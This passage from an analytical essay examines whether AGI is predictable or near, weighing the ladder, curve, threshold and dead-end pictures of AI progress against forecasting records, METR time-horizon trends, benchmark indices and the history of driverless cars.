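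Their example is close to one that would illustrate the ladder. Deep Blue could only play chess. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, led to programs that learned chess with much the same algorithm and broke previous records, and a later one also learned Atari video games. None of these programs could do an everyday errand like buying milk, but some methods are clearly much more general than others. This is good evidence that generality comes in degrees, but it gives no evidence of a threshold, because Deep Blue's chips and AlphaGo's neural networks are already on different rungs of the ladder.

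Yudkowsky and Soares give a different example, which suggests how a threshold might arise. Two people move to a new town. Alice memorizes the way to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps even plan the streets of another town. If many skills depend on the same map, a learner who goes from memorizing routes to understanding the map will gain all of them quickly, including skills nobody set out to teach. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that generality is about how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows, which puts them closer to Chollet than to Narayanan and Kapoor. They also admit that there is no mature theory of generality.

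Yudkowsky has long used chimpanzees to make this point. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, and the two lines separated only six or seven million years ago. An anatomist who knew nothing else might put humans one modest step above chimpanzees. Yet humans have traveled to the moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks to fish for termites. If a modest change in the brain made that difference, a somewhat larger model or a somewhat better training method could produce a similar jump in ability without the laboratory expecting it.

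Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they point out that ancient and modern people barely differ biologically. People with brains like ours have existed for some 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they had no farming, writing or machines. They eventually reached the moon because each generation built on the knowledge and tools of the last, which looks a lot like climbing a ladder.

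But chimpanzees have had as long as people to accumulate knowledge, and they haven't accumulated nearly as much, even when people raised them. So there may well have been a threshold, after which people could begin to accumulate knowledge very slowly. The comparison with human history is less reassuring about AI, because people needed thousands of generations to build up what they know, while a language model takes in much of it during a few months of pretraining. If AI systems crossed such a threshold, the delay that made the human case gradual might be much shorter.

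In 2023, contributors to LessWrong, a forum where many people follow Yudkowsky's work, debated a bolder claim, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Supporters compared general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory, which a computer either has or lacks. They suggested that minds might be similar, and that people can model anything while other animals can't.

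Critics replied that Turing-completeness is a very low bar, since computers passed it in the 1940s without becoming intelligent. One critic asked what the world would look like if there were no threshold, and was told that people would generalize less well and find much of the universe incomprehensible. The critic pointed out that people did find it incomprehensible for most of their history, and came to understand it through a lot of work.

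Another participant suggested how progress could be a matter of degree and still have a threshold. If each idea leads to r further useful ideas, one idea eventually produces a total of 1 + r + r² + …, counting itself, which equals 1/(1 − r) for r between 0 and 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9, and at r = 1 it grows without limit. A steady improvement in r would therefore produce modest gains for a long time and then enormous ones.

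The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast in 2026, but it was at 30% for part of the summer. If general intelligence were a property that systems either have or lack, we would not expect an intermediate score like this. The evidence is weak, because an average over many games can rise smoothly even if a model masters each game suddenly.

### A ladder that may not reach AGI

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticizing AI research in the 1960s, would have objected to both the curve and the ladder. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) revived his argument against what he called the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" toward AI from the start, so that even a trivial advance counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming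 that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, found that people had made the same claim about Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, calling each a first step. She and Dreyfus think such people overlook the obstacle of common sense. The objection also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. When they say that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet," they assume that AGI is somewhere above us on the same ladder.

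They could give up that assumption without losing much. The ladder measures how much work a new task takes, and would do so equally well if AGI were impossible. The monkey is also a poor comparison in one respect, because climbing a tree contributes nothing to building a rocket, whereas people needed deep learning to build pretrained models and pretrained models to build agents. And the fallacy is to treat early success as a guarantee of later success, so avoiding it leaves open whether the later success will come.

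Skeptics have often been wrong about what machines could not do. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, took particular pleasure in Dreyfus's claim that no one could reasonably expect a computer to move a mechanical arm fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players.

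Mitchell was more careful, and her claims have held up better. In 2021 she wrote that deep learning systems often cannot learn the abstract concepts needed to transfer knowledge to new situations. Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles test a similar ability, are evidence against that claim. She also described the systems as brittle, and Rabanser and colleagues found that many of the newest models still do worse when someone rewords a request. Her warning that things easy for people are hard for machines still holds for robots, which are much further behind people at housework than language models are at mathematics.

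Yann LeCun, the best-known of the current skeptics, argues that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes in roughly 16,000 waking hours, about as much data as a large language model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. The comparison shows how much text leaves out, but much of what a child sees is repetitive, so a byte of visual data and a byte of text aren't equally informative.

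LeCun's predictions about particular abilities have a mixed record. In 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would not be able to reason about physical interactions, but Aschenbrenner notes in Situational Awareness that GPT-4 did so easily a year later. LeCun could reply that answering a question about a physical object is different from knowing how to move it, but that is a narrower claim than his original one.

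He has also offered a mathematical argument. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, and can never recover, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a single wrong token ruined an answer, an error rate of one in a thousand would leave only about one in 22,000 answers correct at a length of 10,000 tokens. Yet reasoning models now write answers of that length and solve most competition problems. The formula fails because a model can recover from its errors. DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to recheck its steps during training, and an agent can run a test and fix what it broke. Without this ability, the half-million-line port of Bun would have been hopeless.

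LeCun has been right about memory so far. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in Hendrycks and Song's test, and developers mostly work around the problem with notes and harnesses. Agents have planned better than he expected, at least when they can check their work. He could say that agents trained by reinforcement learning and equipped with tools are no longer just language models, but if every successful addition counts as a departure from language models, no result could show that he was wrong about them.

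Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, makes the skeptical argument closest to the ladder. He lists what people contribute to a generative model, including the training data, the network design, the choice of problems and the prompt. He credits the machine only with adjusting its parameters. In one study he cites, a language model working alone seemed to compete with physicians at diagnosis. The researchers had refined its prompt over many attempts, while the physicians who used the same model wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that much of the intelligence came from whoever wrote the prompt.

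Roitblat thinks that general intelligence also requires insight, and his example is the mutilated checkerboard. Someone cuts two opposite corners off a checkerboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. One could try millions of arrangements, or notice that each domino covers one square of each color and that the missing corners were the same color, so the answer must be no. He says that current models can repeat such insights but could not solve a problem of this kind if nobody had published the answer.

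That was already doubtful by May 2025, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and improve programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. People still chose the problem and wrote the program that scored each attempt, so Roitblat's broader point about human contributions still holds. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it, and would add that his list of these contributions has been getting shorter for users, since people who type a request into a chatbot supply only the problem and the prompt.

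### Observations that would separate the four pictures

Suppose a team chose fifty jobs today, from sorting letters to running a small shop for a year. Every year, they would measure how many hours skilled people need to get the best available AI system to do each job to a fixed standard. They would keep some of the jobs secret so that developers couldn't train their systems for them.

| Picture | What the team should find | What would count against it |
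|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Hours fall sharply for some jobs after a new method appears, and hardly at all for others | Hours fall steadily for all jobs, with no new methods |
| Curve | Hours fall in line with computing power, whatever the method | Computing power grows a hundredfold and the hours stop falling |
| Threshold | Little change in many jobs, then a collapse in nearly all of them, including the secret ones | Systems match people at one job after another, years apart |
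| Dead end | Some jobs stay out of reach for any system built on a language model | Such a system learns an unfamiliar job over several months, as a new employee would |

The curve and the ladder are the hardest to separate, because developers tend to introduce new methods and larger computers together. A laboratory could separate them by running its current training recipe unchanged with 100 times the computing power. If the resulting model could remember what it learned on the job, although nobody had designed it to, Sutton's general lesson would look right even for language models. If the model were better than the old one but had the same gaps, the missing abilities would seem to need new methods. The GPT-4.5 result is weak evidence for the second outcome, but OpenAI used much less than 100 times the computing power it had used for the previous model, and it didn't hold everything else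 fixed.

A threshold is also hard to rule out, even with ten more years of gradual progress, because the team's records would look the same as a ladder's until a system crossed it. The secret jobs would be the most useful part of the test, since a sudden improvement in those would be hard to attribute to the developers' choice of training problems.

Whether language models are a dead end would depend on which kind of system succeeds. If LeCun or someone else built a machine that learned mainly from video and it overtook language models at most of the fifty jobs, then pretrained and instruction-tuned language models would turn out to be a side branch, as expert systems were. If the machine used a language model as one of its parts, LeCun could reasonably claim to have been right, and so could Narayanan and Kapoor.

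## Does the ladder show that AGI is unpredictable?

Suppose that the ladder is the right picture of the history, and that AGI is somewhere above the present rungs. Narayanan and Kapoor never set out a formal argument from there to the claim that nobody can predict AGI, but the passages that Understanding AI quotes from their book suggest one:

1. Each rung so far came from an innovation that few people foresaw.
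2. Nobody knows how many rungs remain below AGI.
3. So nobody can give a date for AGI.

The conclusion that AGI is unpredictable could mean only that nobody can name the year it will arrive, which hardly any forecaster denies. It could also mean that nobody can give a useful probability, such as a 30% chance by 2035, but the premises don't establish that. Physicists can't predict when a particular radium atom will decay, but they can say it has an even chance of decaying within about 1,600 years, because the decay rate has been measured in large numbers of such atoms. The stronger conclusion therefore depends on whether forecasters have anything comparable to those measurements for AI.

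Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, lists three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. The first is induction, which car insurers use when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The second is deduction from a theory. Astronomers who estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact use it along with induction, since physics relates the size of asteroids to how often they hit. Without similar cases or a good theory, a forecaster has only the third, personal judgment, which others can trust if it has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for human extinction, the subject of the essay. They are more favorable to forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores, and call these forecasts "more achievable and meaningful". AGI falls somewhere between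 extinction and these milestones. People have been predicting it for 70 years, so there is at least a record to examine.

### The record of earlier forecasts

In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funding for a summer workshop on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They proposed a "2-month, 10-man" study and expected significant progress on at least one of several problems, including how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They wrote that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of existing computers, more than the machines' lack of speed or memory. According to AI Snake Oil, the pioneers saw AI as a problem of hardware and software, and believed they had just solved the hardware half.

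The proposal gave no date for a machine that could match people, so it is a little unfair to treat it as a failed forecast of AGI. But it suggested that programming was the main thing missing, which would make the stored-program computer close to the last rung anyone would need.

On July 8, 1958, the New York Times reported on a demonstration of Rosenblatt's perceptron for the US Navy, in which a computer learned to tell left from right after 50 attempts. According to the article, the Navy expected the machine to eventually walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence, and later versions would recognize people and translate speech instantly. Software that recognizes faces and translates speech became good enough for everyday use about half a century later, and it runs on neural networks descended from the perceptron. The people behind these claims had picked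 the right method but badly underestimated how much else it needed, including middle layers, backpropagation, graphics chips and the web.

Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within 20 years, but in 1985 the most successful AI products were expert systems. Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

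These examples are famous partly because they are embarrassing. Alan Turing made a better forecast in 1950, when he predicted that in about 50 years a computer could imitate a person in typed conversation well enough that, after five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it. In a 2024 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who had talked to GPT-4 for five minutes took it for a person 54% of the time. If that counts as success, Turing's date was 24 years too early, but he made the forecast when stored-program computers were two years old and nobody had built the four rungs above them.

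He and his successors were worse at predicting what a machine that passed would be like. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI Snake Oil that researchers pursued the Turing test for decades because they assumed that any system that passed would be humanlike in important ways and useful for many complex tasks. Language models arguably pass it but only weakly meet those expectations. A forecaster can therefore be roughly right about when a machine will pass a test and still be wrong about AGI.

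In the best-known systematic study of such predictions, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, going back to 1950, that gave a date for human-level AI. The predictions differed considerably, and the most common kind put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for some people's suspicion that forecasters choose dates just before the end of their own lives, so that AI arrives in time to save them.

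Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of other people, but this widely repeated result came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found the error in 2016, along with the fact that the dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their comparison of past failures with other predictions also needs care, because only predictions of early dates have had time to fail, while a 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in 2070 has not.

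The disagreement among the 95 predictions doesn't depend on the spreadsheet error. It is good evidence that the forecasters had no shared method, but weaker evidence that no method could work. Shane Legg made a forecast in 2011, before AlexNet, that might still succeed. He gave a probability distribution for human-level AI with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025, and he has said that he was reasoning from the growth of computing power and data. If AGI arrives around 2028, Legg will have got the date about right without knowing what the later rungs would be. The argument from unknown rungs overlooks this possibility because it assumes that a forecaster has to count the rungs to get a date, which people who see the history as one curve think is unnecessary.

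### Current forecasts

Forecasters today have far more information than Simon had, but they still disagree by decades. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions, and its figures below come from its list of questions on July 26, 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023.

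| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes several tests, including exam questions and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, which include assembling a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
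| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Some of this spread comes from the definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Given that condition, the experts' even-chance date is 2050, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then, although medians from two questions don't combine exactly. Quoting 2050 without the condition overstates their confidence.

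The last two rows are the most worrying. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet when AI Impacts put the two wordings to different researchers in the same survey, their answers were 69 years apart. Both dates had also moved earlier since the previous year's survey, from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Shifts of 13 and 48 years are large for a single year, and they suggest that researchers were responding to the newest rung more than applying a settled view of how many were left.

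Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of such surveys. AI as Normal Technology mentions criticism that the AI Impacts results suffer from non-response bias, which occurs when the people who answer differ from those who don't. They also ask why averaging should help if most forecasters share the same biases. They object less to predictions of definite events. When they wrote, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate. To count, a machine had only to match people on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they considered this a watered-down version of AGI.

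Forecasters can get a clear answer by asking how AI will do on exams, but that answer covers only exam performance. If they use a richer definition of AGI, they may not find out whether they were right. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people could meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect, after seeing its effects on the world. A prediction of AGI by 2030 might then remain unsettled in 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids much of this problem by asking whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. That question will have an answer, but the answer will depend on who is on the panel.

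*AI 2027* is at the early end of the forecasts. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027. The scenario did not present 2027 as the median estimate, and Kokotajlo's own median when it was published was 2028. The group relies heavily on trends in what models can do, and those trends are the strongest evidence against the view that AI progress is unpredictable.

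### How well the trends have held

METR measures how long a task can be before a model is more likely to fail than succeed. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the model a chance of success of

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length at which p is 50%. With β = 1 and a horizon of four hours, a model would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

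METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The best horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

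One can check how useful the trend would have been. In early 2025, METR's published doubling time was about seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, that rate predicts

60 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 197 minutes

a year later, or a little over three hours. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. The forecaster would have been right that the horizon would keep growing exponentially, and wrong about the result by a factor of almost four.

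An error of that size matters less than it seems to if the growth continues. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven more doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, the horizon would reach a working year around the end of 2027. If each takes seven months, it would do so in the spring of 2030. So people who accept the trend and think a one-year horizon would amount to AGI should disagree by only two or three years. People whose forecasts differ by decades must disagree about whether the trend will continue or what it measures.

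There are good reasons to doubt both points. METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score, and a 50% success rate is far below what most employers would accept. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The trend has therefore become hard to measure at the stage that matters most for AGI.

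The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, adjusting for their difficulty so that it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before.

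Starting from GPT-5 and rising 15 points a year, the score would reach about 166 in September 2026, one point below the actual figure. Epoch AI estimated that rate from data up to December 2025, so only the last nine months test it, but the result is still impressive. Starting from GPT-4 at the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, the score would reach about 153, which is 14 points too low, or nearly a year of progress at the faster rate. The scale also has no mark for AGI. Its units are arbitrary, and a model could gain points for years by improving at what benchmarks cover while still being unable to remember the previous day's work.

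Forecasts for a single benchmark can miss by more. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt hired professional forecasters to predict the best score AI would reach by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is also substantially underestimating progress. Trends across many tests have been easier to predict than results on a single test, presumably because surprises on different tests partly cancel out.

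Kokotajlo's record is the most striking. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. He expected chatbots to become popular and developers to combine many calls to a language model into what he called bureaucracies, which resemble today's agents. He got some of the timing wrong. For example, he thought AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as expert humans in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about nearly all the consequences of AI progress, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" in AI as Normal Technology. His predictions about society, which included a large role for AI propaganda, were overall wrong even about the direction of change, as he has conceded.

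It is hard to know how much weight to give one good forecaster, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and somebody was likely to come close. But Kokotajlo made many connected predictions, which are much harder to get right by luck than a single date.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make predictions with dates. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), a statement that grew out of talks between the two camps, predicts that existing benchmarks will saturate by 2028. It also predicts that, unless strong AGI arrives first, AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. So the two camps agree that a good deal about AI is predictable, at least for a few years ahead.

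### Why a trend does not predict the next rung

These successes mostly concern methods that already existed. Once people know how to pretrain a model, they can predict fairly well how a larger one will score, and they can use scaling laws to calculate its prediction error in advance. Predicting a method that nobody has invented is a different problem. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to forecasting at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like but could not have foreseen electricity or computers.

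Both METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index began to grow faster in 2024, the year OpenAI released its first reasoning model. This fits the ladder well, though it doesn't prove that the new method caused the change. If it did, the earlier trend gave no sign that the change was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same observation about slowdowns in their June 2024 AI Snake Oil essay on scaling. They wrote that the trendline "contains no clue that it is about to plateau", and gave two examples. Airplane speeds stopped rising in the 1970s because fuel efficiency came to matter more than speed in the airplane market. The clock speeds of computer chips stopped rising in the 2000s because chipmakers decided that faster clocks cost too much and were mostly pointless, as the processor no longer limited a computer's overall performance.

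The same essay shows how easily a new method can upset expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor leaned toward the view that language models can't do much beyond what they have seen in training, citing the models' poor results on the ARC puzzles. Six months later, o3 scored 75.7% on them. Their main claim, that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI", could still be right, because o3 depended on a new training method as well as more computing power. But that claim is also a confident prediction about AGI, so Narayanan and Kapoor evidently think people can sometimes know that a method won't be enough without knowing what else is needed.

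The first premise, that few people foresaw each rung, is therefore roughly true but not very strong, because somebody usually did. Turing suggested in 1950 building a machine that learns like a child and then educating it, and the Dartmouth proposal listed networks of artificial neurons among its topics. Aschenbrenner guessed that reinforcement learning would teach models to correct their own errors three months before OpenAI showed that it could. But it was hard to know whom to believe, since other informed people were just as confident about expert systems.

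A forecaster who is sure that continual learning comes next still has to predict when it will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn in AI Snake Oil that what looks like one step may turn out to be several. For instance, there may be no single algorithm that learns efficiently from a few examples in every setting, so people might have to find one method for office work and another for robots. This makes the second premise, about how many rungs remain, the stronger of the two.

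### What follows if rungs arrive at random

To see how much the second premise matters, suppose that the first is completely true and new rungs arrive at random, like radioactive decays. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not an estimate. If the average time between rungs is ten years, the expected number of rungs in the next ten years is m = 1. The chance of getting at least k rungs in that time is

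P(at least k) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

For m = 1, this gives a 63.2% chance of at least one rung, 26.4% of at least two, 8.0% of at least three and 1.9% of at least four. The chances quickly become negligible after that.

If exactly k rungs remain, AGI arrives within ten years when at least k rungs do. Someone who thinks that one, two or three rungs remain, and considers these equally likely, should take the average of the first three figures:

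(63.2% + 26.4% + 8.0%) / 3 ≈ 33%

Someone who thinks that any number of remaining rungs from one to ten is equally likely should average the first ten probabilities, which add up to almost 100%, and get 10%. The total is close to 100% because the sum of P(at least k) over every k equals m, the expected number of rungs climbed, which is 1 here. More generally, if any number of remaining rungs from one to M is equally likely, and M is well above m, the chance of AGI is close to m/M, so it depends on what we assume for both numbers.

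If rungs arrive every five years on average, m = 2, and the two answers become 59% and 20%. The history gives limited guidance about the rate. From Hollerith's census machines in 1890 to InstructGPT in 2022, people added six rungs above the first, or one every 22 years. If reasoning models and agents together count as a rung, people added three from AlexNet in 2012 to 2024, or one every four years. The table gives the chance of AGI within ten years at each rate.

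| Average time between rungs | 1 to 3 rungs remain | 1 to 10 rungs remain |
|---|---|---|
| 22 years | 15% | 5% |
| 10 years | 33% | 10% |
| 5 years | 59% | 20% |
| 4 years | 70% | 25% |

All eight figures are compatible with the same ladder. They would change again if the rate rose as more people and money went into research, or fell as the remaining problems got harder. Each figure would be a quarter lower for anyone who thinks there is a one in four chance that the ladder never reaches AGI.

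The seven rungs already built are a weak basis for estimating how many remain. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued in 1993 that if people observe a process at a random moment, there is a 50% chance that what remains is between one third and three times what has passed. For seven rungs, that gives a 50% chance of between about 2 and 21 more. But nothing suggests that the present is a random moment in the climb, and the number of rungs depends on how Narayanan and Kapoor drew the ladder. It would be nine if they had included compilers and expert systems.

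The calculation also helps explain why failed forecasts change so few minds. Suppose the person who expects one to three more rungs sees a new one arrive, and it isn't AGI. They now expect one or two more, so if rungs still arrive every ten years on average, the chance of AGI in the next decade rises from 33% to 45%. Each disappointment makes the optimist more confident, unless they also admit that there may be more rungs than they thought. Simon and the Dartmouth group needed to revise their upper limit on the number of rungs left, but they could not work out that limit from the rungs they had already climbed.

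A skeptic who says that AGI is very unlikely within ten years has the same difficulty. They have to assume that many rungs remain or that the rungs will take a long time to reach, and the ladder gives no reason to prefer those assumptions to the optimist's.

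## Does the ladder show that AGI is not near?

The ladder alone cannot show that AGI is not near. Narayanan and Kapoor write that nobody knows how many steps remain, but also that people are not very high up yet. If the number of remaining steps is unknown, there could be only one left, and people would then already be very near the top.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that somebody can know several things are missing without knowing how many. On this reading, "not very high up" sets a minimum for the number of remaining rungs and no maximum, so the two remarks are consistent. But even several rungs might not take long to climb. At the rate since 2012, about one rung every four years, the random-arrival calculation gives a 46% chance of at least three more within a decade. They therefore also have to show that the missing methods will take a long time to find or to work well.

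In the passages that Understanding AI quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most human knowledge is tacit, that machines will have to learn much of it by interacting with people, and that driverless cars show how slow this is. They also think that AI researchers concentrate too heavily on the current method and neglect the search for the next one. Their claim that AGI is not near depends on these premises, which could all be true even if computing had never developed in steps.

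### Tacit knowledge

In 1966, the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge by saying that we can know more than we can tell. The clerk who recognizes a complaint but can't define one is an ordinary example.

Tacit knowledge was a serious problem for expert systems. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that the rules in a medical system of the 1970s left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. But machine learning needs only examples of people using their knowledge, so nobody has to explain it. Machines have been picking up tacit knowledge this way for decades, so a machine may be able to learn something even if people can't codify it.

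The argument is stronger for knowledge that leaves few records. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong before the monitors show anything, and a good manager can tell when an employee who says "I'm fine" is about to resign. They usually don't write down what they noticed, so a model has little data to learn from. Hospitals and firms could record much more, but they would need time, money and the consent of the people being recorded.

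Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people, such as drug trials and changes in tax policy. This knowledge is slow to acquire, but it isn't tacit, since researchers publish the results. A five-year drug trial takes five years regardless of who designs it, which limits how quickly AI could improve medicine. But human researchers don't know the results of unfinished trials either, so a machine could match them without that knowledge.

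### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have long looked nearly finished. In 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did about 98% of the steering, while they worked the pedals. Google began its driverless car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. Waymo opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after his prediction.

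Narayanan and Kapoor say that experts had underestimated how hard it is to collect data from real-world interaction and learn from it. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes a 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever made a related point. He said that his Tesla looked as though it could do everything, but that it clearly still had a long way to go in reliability.

The arithmetic of rare events explains much of the delay. If something happens on average once every m miles, a fleet that drives n miles has a chance of

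1 − e^(−n/m)

of encountering it at all. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this kind of reasoning to ask how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. American drivers had about one death per 92 million miles. To be 95% confident that its cars were at least as safe, a company would need to drive about three times that distance, or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

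The same formula suggests that driving is an extreme case. A shop that can tolerate one wrong refund in a thousand needs only about 3,000 refunds without a mistake to reach the same confidence, and a large retailer may process that many in a day. Real-world practice takes many years when the errors that matter are very rare and very serious. Some work that AGI would have to do is like this, including surgery and running a power grid, but much office work is not.

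Driverless taxi services have also grown since *AI Snake Oil* came out. Waymo reported 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, the month before publication, and more than 400,000 a week in February 2026. Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, mostly in China. Waymo took nearly 12 years to open its first metropolitan area to the public, but a little over five more to open the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Waymo estimates that, across 127 million miles, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places.

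These services are still tiny compared with driving as a whole. If the average Waymo ride is five miles long, 400,000 rides a week add up to about 100 million miles a year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 30,000. Other companies have given up, including General Motors, which stopped funding its Cruise taxi service in December 2024, 14 months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

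The history therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how long the first success takes, but less on what happens afterward. Someone who decided in 2015 that driverless taxis were far off was right for five years. What Waymo learned in Phoenix evidently helped it in other cities, since it didn't need another 12 years for each.

People learn to drive in perhaps 50 hours, without encountering most of the dangers they will later have to handle. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that people do this by extending what they already know about the world, and that by the thousandth task a learner can draw on a lot from the previous 999. If future AI systems could do the same, driverless cars would be a poor guide to how long AI would take to learn each new job.

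### Practice where data is cheap

Cotra and Narayanan discussed this possibility in Asterisk magazine in April 2025. Cotra imagined a model that does most of its learning in games, code and simulations, where it can practice easily, and then needs little real-world experience. She suggested that 10 million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. If each example were a legal case, a firm that closed 40 cases every working day would produce 10,000 in a year but would need a thousand years to produce 10 million. Real-world learning could therefore delay AI lawyers far longer if skills transfer poorly than if they transfer well.

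Narayanan agreed that substantial transfer from games to open-ended work, or truly convincing simulations, would be evidence against his view. He added that the consequences of errors matter as well as the cost of data. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that writes reports, was more useful to him than agents that shop, because it doesn't take costly actions in the world.

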